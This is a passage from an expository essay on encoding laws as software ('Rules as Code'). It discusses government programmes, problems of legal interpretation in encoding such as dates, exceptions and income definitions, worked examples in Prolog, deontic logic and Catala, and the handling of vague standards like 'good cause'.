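The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments, drew on the New Zealand work for a general guide, *Cracking the Code* (Mohun and Roberts, 2020). The guide uses "Rules as Code" for any coded version of a rule, but focuses mainly on official code that a government writes alongside the text and publishes for anyone to use. A payroll company could connect its software to the government's code instead of paying its own staff to interpret the law.

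Mohun and Roberts expect this to make the application of rules more consistent and to let policymakers simulate a change before adopting it. Updates could reach every connected system at once. Agencies would also depend less on the few people who remember why their old code works as it does. When unemployment claims surged during the pandemic, New Jersey had to appeal publicly for programmers who could update its 40-year-old computer systems. Most of these benefits were predictions. Mohun and Roberts acknowledge that governments had experimented only a little, and say they knew of no large-scale use anywhere.

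Their criteria resemble the New Zealand ones. A rule is suitable if it is prescriptive, people use it repeatedly, and a coded version would have real social or commercial value. They accept that looser wording is sometimes better, for example in a law against hate speech, because applying it has to take account of the particular case. But they also argue that in a digital world all rules end up precise and specific anyway. This seems too strong, since a court can decide a hate speech case without anyone reducing the law to exact conditions.

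Mohun and Roberts leave several legal questions open, including whether a government would be liable to a business that followed faulty official code. Cost is another concern. British financial regulators found that translating regulation directly into code by hand is expensive at scale, although doing it once for everybody may well be cheaper than having hundreds of firms each do it themselves.

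### Do prescriptive rules have one meaning?

All these criteria assume that one can recognise a prescriptive rule by reading it. Barraclough and his co-authors, in their report for the New Zealand Law Foundation, argue that every rule in natural language needs interpretation. An Australian case, *Smoker v Pharmacy Restructuring Authority*, shows how readers can disagree about an apparently strict provision. The statute required an authority to "comply with the relevant guidelines" that the minister had determined. "Must comply" suggests a binding rule, but "guidelines" suggests advice, and the dispute was over which the provision meant. Words that grant discretion, such as "reasonable", are easy to spot, but an encoder looking for them would have passed this provision as safe. Such a screening is more likely to miss doubts about words that look definite, such as "week", "income" and "guidelines".

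A group at La Trobe University in Australia commented on a draft of the OECD paper. In the first part of Barnes, Casanovas and colleagues (2020), in *Comments on Cracking The Code*, the legal scholar Jeffrey Barnes argues that every Act is incomplete by itself, because its meaning depends on other statutes and on the general law. He does not exaggerate the difficulty, and he notes that, according to Australia's highest court, the legal meaning of a provision is ordinarily its grammatical meaning. He is more concerned about what status the code would have, and he considers three possibilities:

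- If the code had the authority of law and stopped courts from deciding for themselves, it would breach the separation of powers in Australia.
- If the code were an official aid to reading the Act, it would resemble the worked examples that some statutes contain. When an example conflicts with the rule, the rule prevails. The code's reasoning would also have to be apparent to ordinary members of parliament, or nobody could attribute it to them.
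- If the code only supported administrative work, Barnes sees some case for it in routine matters, but he thinks that calling it "official" would mislead people.

The draft the group read proposed an "authoritative" version of the rules. The published paper proposes an "official" one, a weaker word, but Barnes would not allow it for an administrative tool either.

Louis de Koker, in the same collection, thinks a list of suitable rule types is not enough. He wants a public impact assessment before anyone encodes a rule. Encoders can provide only for the exceptions they foresee, so somebody will have to correct the cases they missed, and de Koker would subtract that cost from the promised savings. He also wants agencies to say in advance who will answer for mistakes. His example is a 2014 letter in which the Australian tax office agreed to accept A$839,115.43, including interest, from a taxpayer,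 Mr Pintarich. He paid on time, but the office then claimed about A$335,000 in further interest. The official responsible had keyed details into a template and sent the letter without reading it. A majority of the Federal Court sided with the tax office because nobody there had decided to waive the interest. As de Koker says, the case did not involve encoded law, but an agency that could disown its own letter might also try to disown its code.

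Advocates reply that people already make these interpretations, only less visibly. Digital.govt.nz, the New Zealand government's digital services site, points out that agencies and companies have long interpreted rules subjectively and built the results into their software. Mohun and Roberts make the same argument against the fear that programmers will take over from judges. On this view, if a government declines to publish an encoding, the public is left with many private ones that outsiders can't inspect. The New Zealand site also calls the computer a "brutal mirror", because it has none of the team's background assumptions and people therefore have to state them.

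This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that refusing to encode a law keeps interpretation out of software. It is a weaker reply to Barnes, because it gives the encoder no authority to choose a meaning. A shared encoding also spreads each mistake to everyone who uses it, though sharing makes the mistake easier to find and correct. If the gaps in a provision appear only when somebody tries to encode it, as they did in the accident compensation trial, reading the provision is a poor way to judge whether it is suitable for encoding. It would be safer to encode a small part first and be willing to abandon it.

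### The programmes by 2026

New Zealand's business ministry had taken over Better Rules by 2019. The Department of Internal Affairs' *DIA's Service Innovation Lab closes* then announced that the Lab would shut on 30 June 2020 and that the agencies leading its projects would continue them. The OECD's *Better Rules, Better Outcomes* suggests some of the difficulties. Practitioners had started the work without a senior sponsor, and having to win over senior officials afterwards delayed it. The idea also appealed more to software developers than to policy staff and drafters, who might see it as a threat to their professions. The Parliamentary Counsel Office (2025) set out a bill to make its website the single point of access to New Zealand's legislation. That would help people find the text, but it is a much more modest aim than an official version that computers can run.

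France has the longest record of these governments. It developed OpenFisca, an open-source model of tax and benefit law, in 2011 to estimate the effects of reforms. By 2018 the model contained 3,963 coded elements of French legislation. Mohun and Roberts describe a French website built on it that could check someone's eligibility for 30 benefits in under seven minutes. The Australian state of New South Wales started its programme in 2018. By 2020 it had split its code into a separate module for each law and was building tools for agencies to encode their own rules, rather than have a central team encode everything. Denmark instead drafts new laws to suit digital administration.

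Hesse (2026), in *Gesetze als Programmcode*, reports that Germany's digital ministers have approved a three-year trial called "Law as Code", due to start in early 2027. The federal government, the states and local authorities will test whether machine-readable laws can simplify and automate administrative procedures.

The New Zealand, French and Australian encodings lack the legal authority of the statutes they are based on. SmartStart linked users to more authoritative information about each benefit, and anyone can contribute code to OpenFisca. Governments build and use these tools, but a person who disagrees with a result can still rely on the statute.

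### A test for a single provision

Someone deciding whether to encode a provision can ask four questions:

1. Will people use the rule often enough to repay the cost of encoding it and keeping the code up to date? If not, leave it as text.
2. Can someone establish every condition from facts, without judging what is fair, reasonable or sufficient? If not, encode only the parts around the judgement.
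3. If two people separately work through a dozen awkward cases, do they get the same results? Where they differ and the law does not supply the answer, get a decision from someone with the authority to give one before writing the code.
4. If the code turns out to be wrong, who will notice, correct the past decisions and bear the cost? If nobody can say, do not launch it.

The age limit on a benefit for children under 18 is a good candidate for encoding. The agency will apply it to every claim and needs only a date of birth. The awkward cases will raise the questions about birthdays that came up with the Irish pension, and an official can settle those in advance. But age limits are usually combined with other conditions. The rates rebate definition also requires the ratepayer to be the child's main carer, and if separated parents share the care equally, the date of birth will not show which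 of them qualifies.

Suppose that a benefit falls by 30 cents for every dollar of weekly income above $200. A parent earns $260 a week and receives another $50 in child support. If child support does not count as income, the benefit falls by $18; if it does, it falls by $33. The arithmetic is easy to encode, but the encoder has to use the definition of income that applies to this benefit, not one from another part of the system. Working one case by hand and printing it beside the formula also helps, and would have exposed the missing brackets in the New Zealand example within minutes.

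A duty on employers to take "reasonable steps" to prevent injuries is easily used often enough to justify encoding, but applying it takes judgement as well as facts. Two careful people may disagree about whether a small workshop needs a second guard rail, and the statute leaves that decision to an inspector or a court. An agency can still encode who counts as an employer, when an accident report is due and whether an inspector has recorded a finding. The New Zealand group advised drafters to place uncertain conditions as late as possible in the order of decisions, so that definite ones can settle many cases first. Replacing the duty with a checklist of ten safety measures would change the law, although the checklist would be easy to encode. The program would treat an employer who completed the list as compliant, even if the employer had broken the statute by ignoring an obvious danger that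 the list didn't cover.

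## Translating a provision into rules, step by step

Once an agency has chosen a provision, somebody has to turn its sentences into conditions and results. The encoder fixes the version in force, works out the logical structure, defines the terms, puts the exceptions in order, settles dates and rounding, chooses data to stand for each legal fact and decides what happens when data are missing. In practice, encoders go back and forth between these steps, and the text may leave a choice open at any of them. An invented provision will serve as the example:

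> (1) A payment of 300 a month is due to anyone who has been resident for at least six months and whose monthly income does not exceed 2,000.
>
> (2) No payment is due to a full-time student.

A woman arrives in the country on 31 August and claims the payment on 28 February, in a year that is not a leap year. She earns 2,050 a month before tax and 1,850 after tax, and she is not a student.

### Which version applies

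Suppose subsection (1) required only three months' residence until the legislature raised this to six on 1 January. The claimant had completed three months by early December. If the amending law does not address people like her, the new rule presumably governs a claim made in February. But the amending law may contain a transitional provision that keeps the old rule for anyone who arrived before the change, in which case she meets the residence condition. Such provisions often come at the end of the amending law, so an encoder who reads only the current main text will miss them.

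Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, measured the effect of encoding one transitional provision. In 2015 South Korea introduced new size limits for small and medium enterprises, but firms that had qualified under the old rules kept their status until 31 March 2018. Bae encoded the rules and compared the results with the status listed companies stated in their annual reports, for 10,901 company-years. Adding the transitional provision raised agreement from 83–86% to 89–90%.

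The transitional provision did not make clear whether a firm above the new limits lost its status as soon as the provision expired or received a further three years' grace. Bae read it as giving no grace, and the annual reports matched that reading in 130 of the 189 company-years where the two readings gave different results. Companies can misread the law too, so this is better evidence of what they did than of what the provision means, and Bae does not treat the question as settled.

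Using the newest document can also be a mistake. The US tax authority publishes many of the amounts for a tax year the autumn before that year begins. A program that always picks the latest document published before the decision date will sometimes apply next year's amounts.

The rest of the example assumes that the six-month rule applies to the claimant.

### Structure and terms

The encoder next breaks the provision into conditions and connects them with "and", "or" and "not". Subsection (1) has two conditions, and a person must meet both. Like the Irish pension section, it does not expressly exclude everyone else, so an encoder who writes `else refuse` after the two conditions is adding that exclusion. That reading is usually safe for a benefit, because an agency needs a legal basis for paying anyone, but the encoder still has to check the other sections for another way to qualify.

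The word "unless" causes the same difficulty. Ma and Wilson describe how Allen found two readings of "*y* unless *x*" in an American patent statute. The first is that *y* follows if *x* is absent. The second adds that *y* does not follow if *x* is present. If the invented law had a single sentence ending "unless the person is a full-time student", the first reading would leave open whether the agency could pay a student on some other ground.

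The next step is to work out what the terms mean. The law may define "income" in its own definitions section, in another Act that it refers to, or in a general law on interpretation, and a court may have ruled on it. Suppose none of these settles whether "income" means income before or after tax, and the claimant is 50 over the limit before tax but 150 under it after tax. People use the word in both senses. If the payment is meant to relieve hardship, income after tax seems more relevant, because that is what she can spend. But income before tax is easier to check and does not change whenever tax rates do.

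In *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches*, Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024) describe facing this sort of problem when they encoded an Australian statute on the sale of financial products and the regulator's guide to it. They treat a clause as ambiguous when a plain reading does not produce a definite outcome and the encoder has to look beyond the clause. Whether an encoder notices the ambiguity depends on the cases they test. Someone who tested subsection (1) only on people earning 1,000 or 5,000 would conclude that "income" was clear.

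A definition elsewhere in the law can also force the encoder to revise the structure of the rules. In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (1986), Sergot, Sadri and colleagues began with the rule that a parent is a mother or a father. They then reached a section under which a man was the father only of his legitimate children, and another under which a child could become legitimate when the parents later married. Whether someone was a parent therefore depended on the date, so the team had to change every rule that mentioned parents.

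### General rules and exceptions

Statutes tend to give the general rule first and the exceptions later, sometimes much later. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) uses the American tax rule on selling a home as its main example. The rule's first paragraph exempts the profit from income tax if the seller has owned and lived in the home for two of the past five years. The next paragraph limits the exemption to $250,000. Later paragraphs raise the limit to $500,000 for certain married couples and withdraw the whole exemption from anyone who used it for another sale within the previous two years.

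Programmers usually work in the opposite order, testing for the most specific case first and the general case last. According to *CUTECat* (2024), the statutory pattern of a base case with scattered exceptions is hard to express in ordinary programming languages. An encoder who uses one has to gather the exceptions from across the statute and rearrange them, which makes the result hard to check against the text.

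Exceptions can also conflict with each other. Suppose the legislature adds a third subsection:

> (3) The payment is due to anyone who cares for a disabled relative.

A full-time student who cares for a disabled brother falls under both (2) and (3). The legislature may have wanted to pay all carers, including students, or it may have wanted only to excuse carers from the income limit and assumed that students would remain excluded. The text does not rank the two subsections, so the encoder has to decide how the rules treat the student carer.

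### When six months have passed

Adding six months to 31 August gives 31 February, which does not exist. *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (Monat, Fromherz and Merigoux, 2024) describes three ways a program can handle such a date. It can round down to the last day of the month (here 28 February), round up to the first day of the next month (1 March), or stop and report an error. The claimant completes her six months on the day she claims if the program rounds down, but is a day short if it rounds up.

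As with the Irish pensioner born on 29 February, the choice of software often determines the result. Java's standard date library rounds down and offers no alternative. The `date` command in a common set of Unix tools carries the surplus days into the next month, so 31 February becomes 3 March. Even functions within the same spreadsheet program can give inconsistent results. In Google Sheets, one function adds 18 years to 29 February 2004 and gives 28 February 2022, while another counts only 17 full years between those dates.

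Adding months in steps can also give a different date from adding them all at once, which does not happen with ordinary numbers. Two months after 31 March is 31 May. Adding one month at a time gives 30 April, because April has no 31st, and then 30 May. A programmer who merges two such steps to tidy the code may change the date on which somebody qualifies.

The law sometimes specifies how to count months. The French code of civil procedure rounds deadlines down, but it applies only to procedure. Some European Community legislation treats a month as 30 days, which would make the six months 180 days. By 28 February, the claimant has been resident for 181 days, so she would qualify by one day under that method. Where the law does not specify a method, Monat and colleagues regard the choice of rounding as itself a legal rule. They warn that people who lose out could challenge an agency's arbitrary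 choice in court.

Few claims depend on this choice. In a year without a leap day, only seven arrival dates have no matching date six months later: 31 March, 31 May, 29, 30 and 31 August, 31 October and 31 December. Even then, the direction of rounding changes the answer only if the person claims on the last day of the month in which the six months end. Ordinary testing would probably miss so few cases.

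Monat and colleagues therefore built a tool that checks whether rounding dates up or down could change the final result of a calculation. For example, the choice never affects whether a date falls on or before 15 March, because rounding only decides between the last day of one month and the first day of the next. They applied the tool to a French housing benefits program of about 20,000 lines, including the legal text, and found two problematic date calculations. After extracting more of the date comparisons by hand, they found another 16, ten of which could matter only for dates before 2023.

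The team decided to round up in the program's age tests, and tried to ask the agencies that run the real system what they do. But the team thought it would be better to calculate both ways and use whichever result favours the claimant, in line with a general principle of French social security law. Under that approach, the woman in the example would meet the residence condition.

Amounts of money need rounding rules too. If someone earns 24,005 a year, a twelfth of that is just over 2,000.41, which exceeds the limit. A program that first rounds to the nearest whole unit gets 2,000 and pays. Catala uses exact numbers, which prevents accidental rounding errors, but somebody still has to decide whether the law calls for rounding, and at what stage.

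The two ways of counting months and the two meanings of income give four readings of subsection (1):

| | Income before tax: 2,050 | Income after tax: 1,850 |
|---|---|---|
| Six months end on 28 February | Refused, income too high | Paid |
| Six months end on 1 March | Refused on both conditions | Refused, one day short |

Only one of the four versions pays the claimant, yet a competent encoder could adopt any of them in good faith. Burdon and colleagues cite an experiment in which legally trained coders produced significantly different versions of the same text. The choice of how to measure income matters more than the choice of how to round. If the encoder rounds up, the claimant can apply again the next day. If the encoder uses income before tax, the program will keep rejecting her for as long as her pay stays the same, and it will also reject everyone else whose income is over the limit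 only before tax.

### Records and missing information

A program works with records of residence and income. For residence, the encoder might use a passport stamp, a tenancy agreement or registration with the local authority. If the claimant landed on 31 August but registered on 5 September, the stamp and the registration give different starting dates. The encoder also has to decide whether a fortnight abroad at Christmas interrupts her residence.

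A payslip shows one month's income, and a tax return shows a whole year's. An agency that divides the yearly figure by twelve has turned "monthly income" into an average. This step went badly wrong in one of the benefit systems discussed later. Technical decisions about which record to use and how to convert it change who qualifies.

Sometimes the record is incomplete. Suppose the agency does not know whether the claimant is a student. The program could refuse her, pay her or put the claim on hold until somebody asks. Refusing her means she has to prove she is not a student, and paying her means the agency has to prove she is. Statutes sometimes settle who has to prove what, for example with the words "unless the contrary is shown", and the encoder should follow the statute when they do. Otherwise, the default behaviour of the programming language may determine what happens to the claim.

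### The British Nationality Act in logic

In logic programming, the programmer writes down conclusions and the conditions for each, and the software works backwards from a question to the facts that would prove it. Sergot and colleagues, at Imperial College London, used a language of this kind called Prolog. In their style, the first two subsections of the invented provision would look roughly like this:

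```
x is due a payment on date d
  if x has been resident for six months on date d
  and x has monthly income m on date d
  and m is at most 2000
  and not [x is excluded by subsection 2 on date d]

x is excluded by subsection 2 on date d
  if x is a full-time student on date d
```

The software tries to prove each condition in turn by applying another rule, looking up stored data, doing a calculation or asking the user. It treats `not [Q]` as true when every attempt to prove Q has failed. Logicians call this negation as failure, and it relies on the closed-world assumption that anything the program cannot prove is false.

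If the record contains nothing about the claimant's studies, the program cannot prove that she is a student, so it does not exclude her. If her income is missing, the program cannot prove that she is under the limit, so it does not pay her. Missing information therefore helps her when it concerns an exception and harms her when it concerns a condition of entitlement. This division of the burden of proof may be reasonable, but it results from how the software handles the word "not".

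Sergot and colleagues thought it natural to assume that an exception does not apply if nobody can show that it does. They also saw that this kind of assumption, called the closed-world assumption, is unsafe when some other law might lead to the same conclusion, and it gave the wrong answer for section 1 of the Act. Under that section, a child born in the United Kingdom is a British citizen if either parent is a citizen or has settled there. A newborn found abandoned counts as meeting these conditions unless the contrary is shown. A direct translation makes the baby a citizen if the program cannot prove that the baby was *not* born to a qualifying parent. This rule contains two negatives, and the program can go wrong if it treats both as failure to prove. When the parents are unknown, it cannot prove that either of them qualifies. It therefore concludes that neither does, takes the contrary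 as shown and denies the baby citizenship, even though the rule on abandoned newborns is meant for such cases.

The team solved this by defining what counts as showing the contrary: both parents have been identified and neither qualifies. A baby whose parents are unknown is therefore a citizen. The team also noticed that the Act had no provision for cases where the parents are found later and do not qualify.

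Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in July and August 1983 without expert legal help. The team estimated that the complete Act contained about 500 rules. A demonstration with about 150 of them ran on a computer with 128 kilobytes of memory and could explain why it was asking a question or how it had reached an answer. The team tested it on only a limited number of real and imaginary people because they never intended it for official use. COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, notes that the program did not have to represent vague terms such as "good character", because a user could confirm that they applied.

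According to the 1986 paper, the Act contained fewer imprecise passages than the team had expected, and they could usually identify the intended meaning easily. Burdon and colleagues object that the team treated such passages as problems of logic rather than questions of legal interpretation. The team's treatment of the abandoned baby supports this criticism. The Act deems the baby to meet the conditions for citizenship by birth, and the team recognised that this implies citizenship from the day of birth. But nobody may know that day, so their program starts citizenship on the day the baby is found, which they called a reasonable approximation. It probably is, and it would be easy to change, but it differs from the Act's rule.

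### Obligations and priorities

Defeasible deontic logic adds markers for obligations, permissions and prohibitions, and an explicit order of priority among rules. A defeasible rule holds unless a stronger rule or an exception displaces it. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, write such rules in the form *r*: *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ ⇒ *c*, where *r* is the rule's name, the *a*'s are its premises and *c* is its conclusion. The invented provision becomes:

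```
r1: resident_six_months(X), income_within_limit(X) => [O] pay(X)
r2: full_time_student(X) => [O] -pay(X)
r2 > r1
```

`[O]` marks an obligation and the minus sign means "not", so `r1` obliges the agency to pay and `r2` obliges it not to. The last line gives `r2` priority. To prove that the agency must pay someone, the software must find a rule with that conclusion whose premises are all satisfied. It must then show that every rule for the opposite conclusion either does not apply or is defeated by a stronger rule. For a student with a low income, both rules apply and `r2` defeats `r1`.

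The encoder of `r2` must also choose how to read "No payment is due." It may mean that the agency must not pay a student, as in the version above, or only that the agency need not pay, which an encoder would write as `[P] -pay(X)`, where `[P]` marks a permission. On the second reading, the agency could still pay a student if it had some other power to do so. The logic program could not express this difference, so its encoder might never have thought about it.

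For the student carer, the encoder adds `r3: carer(X) => [O] pay(X)`. If nobody states a priority between `r2` and `r3`, each blocks the other, and the software can prove neither that the agency must pay nor that it must not. The logic program would deny payment to student carers if the encoder happened to repeat the line about subsection 2 in the rule for carers, and grant it otherwise. Neither version would show that the law was unclear.

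Horner and colleagues applied this logic to an Australian code on how telephone companies handle complaints. The code forbids a company to close a complaint unless the customer consents or the company has followed one of several procedures. This translates into a general prohibition on closing complaints and a separate permission for each exception. The team was testing whether language models could write such rules, and some of the drafts contained errors. One listed all the permissions but left out the general prohibition, so it never forbade a company to close a complaint. Another unnecessarily repeated every exception in the prohibition. The team wanted such help because encoding by hand is slow. They cite anecdotal reports that an experienced coder manages only four or five pages a day, and say a recent experiment confirms this.

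### Catala's default rules

Catala's designers based the language on the pattern of a general rule with exceptions. In slightly simplified form, an encoder could write the invented provision as:

```
scope Payment:
  definition payment equals
    if resident_six_months and monthly_income <= $2,000
    then $300 else $0

  exception definition payment
    under condition full_time_student
    consequence equals $0
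```

A scope is a group of related definitions, and the word `exception` gives the second definition priority over the first. The software that translates Catala into an executable program gathers all the definitions of `payment`, wherever they appear in the file, into what Merigoux and colleagues call a default term. They write it as ⟨*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ | *c* :- *v*⟩, where the *e*'s are exceptions, *c* is the condition of the general rule and *v* is its result. The program checks the exceptions first:

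- If exactly one exception applies, the program returns its result.
- If two or more apply, the program stops and reports a conflict.
- If none applies and *c* is true, the program returns *v*.
- If none applies and *c* is false, the term has no value.

If the encoder adds subsection (3) as another exception, a student carer triggers both exceptions and the program stops. Merigoux and colleagues say that such a conflict indicates either a programming error or a flaw in the law. Here the flaw is in the law. The encoder can remove the conflict by labelling subsection (2) and making subsection (3) an exception to it, after which student carers receive 300. But this adds a priority that the statute does not contain, so someone with authority to interpret the statute should approve it. The conflict appears only when the program runs on someone who is both a student and a carer, so an encoder who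 never tests that case may not discover it before a real student carer makes a claim.

Catala is stricter than the logic program about missing information. A Catala program stops if it needs a value that nobody has supplied. But a condition that the encoder defines with rules is false unless some rule makes it true, so a forgotten rule can still lead to a refusal without warning.

In 2021 the language had no built-in year, so the team had to write the "2 years" in the American home-sale rule as 730 days, relying on a tax regulation that counts a year as 365 days. The date library that Monat and colleagues later added can work with months and years, but by default it stops whenever a date needs rounding. An encoder can set the rounding direction for a whole scope, for example with `date rounding increasing`, and should give a legal reason for the choice.

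With the default setting, the woman who arrived on 31 August would get an error message instead of a decision. This would happen even if she claimed in July, when she has plainly been resident long enough, because the program would still have to calculate 31 February. Stopping prevents the program from making an unauthorised choice, but the agency then needs staff to deal with the stopped claims, and the claimant has to wait for her money.

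### Following the structure of the statute

Encoders in all three traditions try to keep one piece of code for each piece of the law. Sergot and colleagues valued this because it gave them more confidence in the encoding and made the encoding easier to update when the law changed. If the legislature repeals the exclusion of students, the encoder deletes the rule for subsection (2). If the encoder had merged everything into one long condition, someone would have to work out which parts came from subsection (2) and whether anything else depended on them.

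In Catala, each piece of code sits directly below the paragraph of law it encodes. Merigoux and colleagues chose wordy commands over compact symbols after consulting lawyers, so a lawyer who cannot program can compare a paragraph with the few lines of code beneath it.

The resemblance is limited because a later section can change the meaning of an earlier one, as the definition of "father" did. The code for the earlier section then has to change even though that section's text has not. Sergot and colleagues found that once they had hundreds of rules, whether a change was easy was largely a matter of luck. Some provisions are also hard to translate directly. The Nationality Act refers to people who would have become citizens if they had not died. To encode this, the team had to work out what the drafter meant and write a separate set of rules for the dead, which was tedious and undid the drafter's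 attempt to be brief.

Code that closely resembles a provision can also give false reassurance. Burdon and colleagues point out that Australian courts now read provisions in context, so the best reading of a section may depend on material far away from it. A lawyer who compares subsection (1) with the line `monthly_income <= $2,000` will find a perfect match, whatever "income" means in the agency's data.

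### Leith's criticism

The legal scholar Philip Leith argued in a 1986 article, *Fundamental Errors in Legal Logic Programming*, that the Imperial College group had misunderstood both law and logic. The dispute reached the pages of the *Guardian*. Leith restates the criticism and describes how people received it in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System* (2010).

Leith's main objection is that the meaning of a rule develops as lawyers argue opposing positions, so law is not a set of settled rules that someone can just write down. When he and John Morison interviewed barristers, they found that barristers valued knowledge of procedure more than knowledge of the rules. One barrister said that the success of almost every case depended on the judge. Leith imagines two parties in court, each waving a printout from its own computer as proof that it should win.

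Leith also argues that the builders of legal expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a lawyer's expertise, never found out what their users needed. One designer wrote a sentencing program for magistrates that never got beyond a demonstration. Leith blames this partly on generous public funding and partly on a generation of lawyers who had learned from Hart to think most law is clear.

Robert Kowalski, who led the group, replied in the *Guardian* in April 1987. Sergot returned to the dispute in 2002 and, by Leith's account, rejected most or all of his criticisms. The group had already partly answered them in its original paper on the Nationality Act, where it wrote that it was only applying rules mechanically to individual cases, not trying to simulate legal reasoning. It had also chosen an Act that was too new to have any case law. Leith responds that the group made much bigger claims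 elsewhere. In 1982 Sergot wrote that the law, once put into suitable logic, could work as "a program which interprets the law".

Leith is convincing about the bigger claims. In 2001 Kowalski himself admitted that logic programming had not fulfilled some of its most ambitious promises, although he was mainly discussing its failure to replace other programming languages. Leith's criticism of the logic is weaker. He describes the group's ordinary "if … then" rules as counterfactuals, or statements about what would have happened in other circumstances. But the real counterfactuals in the Act were phrases like the one about people who had died, which the group acknowledged as difficulties.

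His evidence about barristers also comes mostly from disputes, which Schauer considers unrepresentative of the law. A benefits agency decides many claims that nobody contests, and the narrower aim of the 1986 paper suits those fairly well, but it suits the case of the woman who claimed on 28 February much less well. If she appeals, her lawyer will argue that the six months ended that day and that "income" means income after tax, and the agency's lawyer will have a reasonable answer to both points. Meanwhile, the agency will decide every similar claim using whichever reading its encoder chose.

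## Handling terms that call for judgement

"Monthly income" had two plausible meanings, so somebody with authority could choose one and the encoder could write it down. Terms such as "reasonable", "suitable" and "good cause" offer no short list of meanings to choose from. An invented provision on unemployment benefit shows the difficulty:

> The agency may withhold a week's benefit from a claimant who misses an appointment without good cause.

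Lawyers call this kind of provision a standard, because whoever applies it has to assess each case as it arises. If the legislature had written "without giving 24 hours' notice", lawyers would call the provision a rule, in the narrow sense of one that fixes its conditions in advance. Drafters choose between the two deliberately. The legislative drafter Matthew Waddington told Soni and Adithya, in *On Rules as Code, Legislative Drafting, and Discretion*, that "reasonable" is a perfectly acceptable word in a statute, provided the statute makes clear who decides what is reasonable. Here the agency decides and, on appeal, a tribunal. A program's designers have to choose how it will handle the words "good cause", and their choice can move that decision to someone else.

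### A fixed list

The encoder can replace the phrase with conditions that the agency can check in its records. Under a short list, the agency might excuse anyone who gave 24 hours' notice or has a medical certificate for the day. A longer list might add a child's admission to hospital, a cancelled train, and a letter that the agency sent to the wrong address. The table compares both lists with an official who spends ten minutes on the phone with each claimant. The "right answer" is what an ideal tribunal that knew all the facts would decide.

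| Claimant | Right answer | Short list | Longer list | Official |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana had flu and has a certificate | Excuse | Excuse | Excuse | Excuse |
| Ben rang two days before his father's funeral | Excuse | Excuse | Excuse | Excuse |
| Chloe rang two days before a concert | Penalise | Excuse (wrong) | Excuse (wrong) | Penalise |
| Dan has a certificate for a sprained finger | Penalise | Excuse (wrong) | Excuse (wrong) | Penalise |
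| Ela's son went into hospital that morning | Excuse | Penalise (wrong) | Excuse | Excuse |
| Farid's train was cancelled | Excuse | Penalise (wrong) | Excuse | Excuse |
| Grace had moved, but the agency wrote to her old address | Excuse | Penalise (wrong) | Excuse | Excuse |
| Hugo overslept, and his train was also cancelled | Penalise | Penalise | Excuse (wrong) | Excuse (wrong) |
| Iris forgot | Penalise | Penalise | Penalise | Penalise |
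| Jonas stopped to help at a road accident | Excuse | Penalise (wrong) | Penalise (wrong) | Penalise (wrong) |
| **Wrongful refusals / acceptances of the excuse** | | **4 / 2** | **1 / 3** | **1 / 1** |

Adding items to the list corrects the results for Ela, Farid and Grace, but it also lets Hugo through, because his train really was cancelled while he was asleep. The official wrongly accepts Hugo, who mentions only the train, and wrongly rejects Jonas, who has nothing to support his story.

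These ten cases were chosen to be difficult, and the list would do better on a real caseload. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 missed appointments are like Ana's or Iris's, and the other 100 divide evenly among the remaining eight types. The longer list gets half of those 100 wrong, which makes 50 mistakes. The official gets a quarter of them wrong, which makes 25. But if the official also gets 3% of the simple cases wrong, that adds 27 mistakes, for a total of 52. Whether a list is more accurate than human judgement therefore depends on how many cases are unusual and how careful the officials are, and an agency can measure both.

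The total does not reflect that a different official might have believed Jonas when he said he had stopped at an accident. The online form offers him five reasons, and stopping at an accident is not one of them. By writing that list, the encoder decided his case and penalised everyone else who stops at an accident.

In a 1988 paper on open texture, Trevor Bench-Capon and Marek Sergot rejected the method of replacing a vague term with a precise test. They thought it imposed an interpretation that nobody had justified and that the courts might not share. Bench-Capon's later *Open Texture and Argumentation* illustrates this with an imaginary heating supplement for pensioners whose home is "hard to heat". A programmer could test for this by the size of the heating bill, but a pensioner who cannot afford to turn the heating on would have a low bill in a very cold house.

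### Points and weights

Instead of a list, the encoder can give points for each relevant factor and excuse anyone who reaches a set total. Suppose an event outside the claimant's control earns 3 points, documentary proof earns 2 and advance notice earns 2. Each appointment missed earlier in the year takes off 1 point, and the pass mark is 4. Chloe and Dan now get 2 points each, so the program rightly penalises them. Ela gets 5 and is excused. But if she has already missed two appointments that year, she drops to 3 and loses her benefit, although her son's emergency is just as serious.

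Whoever sets the weights decides such cases. Bench-Capon and Sergot were scornful of the numerical methods then in use, fuzzy logic and probabilities, because nobody could sensibly determine the numbers. They wrote that "the appearance of precision and the appearance of generality are spurious". The factors can also call for judgement themselves. Jonas chose to stop his car, so somebody still has to judge whether the accident was "outside his control", and he gets only 3 points even if they decide that it was.

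If developers have enough past decisions, they can calculate the weights from those instead of choosing them by hand. Bench-Capon and Visser, in *Open Texture and Ontologies in Legal Information Systems*, describe several systems that do this, some based on neural networks. They warn that a network with too many inputs for the number of cases will probably give strange results. Weights calculated from past decisions, like any model trained on them, would also reproduce officials' habits, such as disbelieving people without papers.

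The legal theorist Jaap Hage developed a method that does not use numbers. In his logic, each consideration is a reason for or against a conclusion, and the encoder states which reasons outweigh which. Several weak reasons can together defeat a strong one, and people can argue about the ranking. This is closer to how an official would explain a decision, but somebody still has to supply the ranking.

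### Asking the claimant or an official

The encoder can also let the user decide whether the term applies, as the British Nationality Act program did with "good character". Bench-Capon and Visser point out that such a program treats "showed good cause for late claim" exactly like "aged over 65 years", and works from whatever answer the user gives.

If the agency asks claimants the question, the result depends on how well they know the law. Ela may answer "no" because she assumes that only her own illness counts, while Hugo answers "yes". Bench-Capon makes the same point about the heating supplement. A court might have ruled that any house with a resident over eighty counts as hard to heat, and a pensioner who answered from common sense would not know this. On a better form, claimants would describe what happened and somebody else would classify it.

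If the agency asks an official to decide, the decision stays where the statute placed it, and the program only handles what follows, such as calculating the deduction. Of the methods so far, only this one can excuse Jonas, provided the official believes him. It takes staff time, and officials differ in how strict they are, so a stricter one might tell Farid that he should have caught an earlier train.

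### Gardner's easy and hard questions

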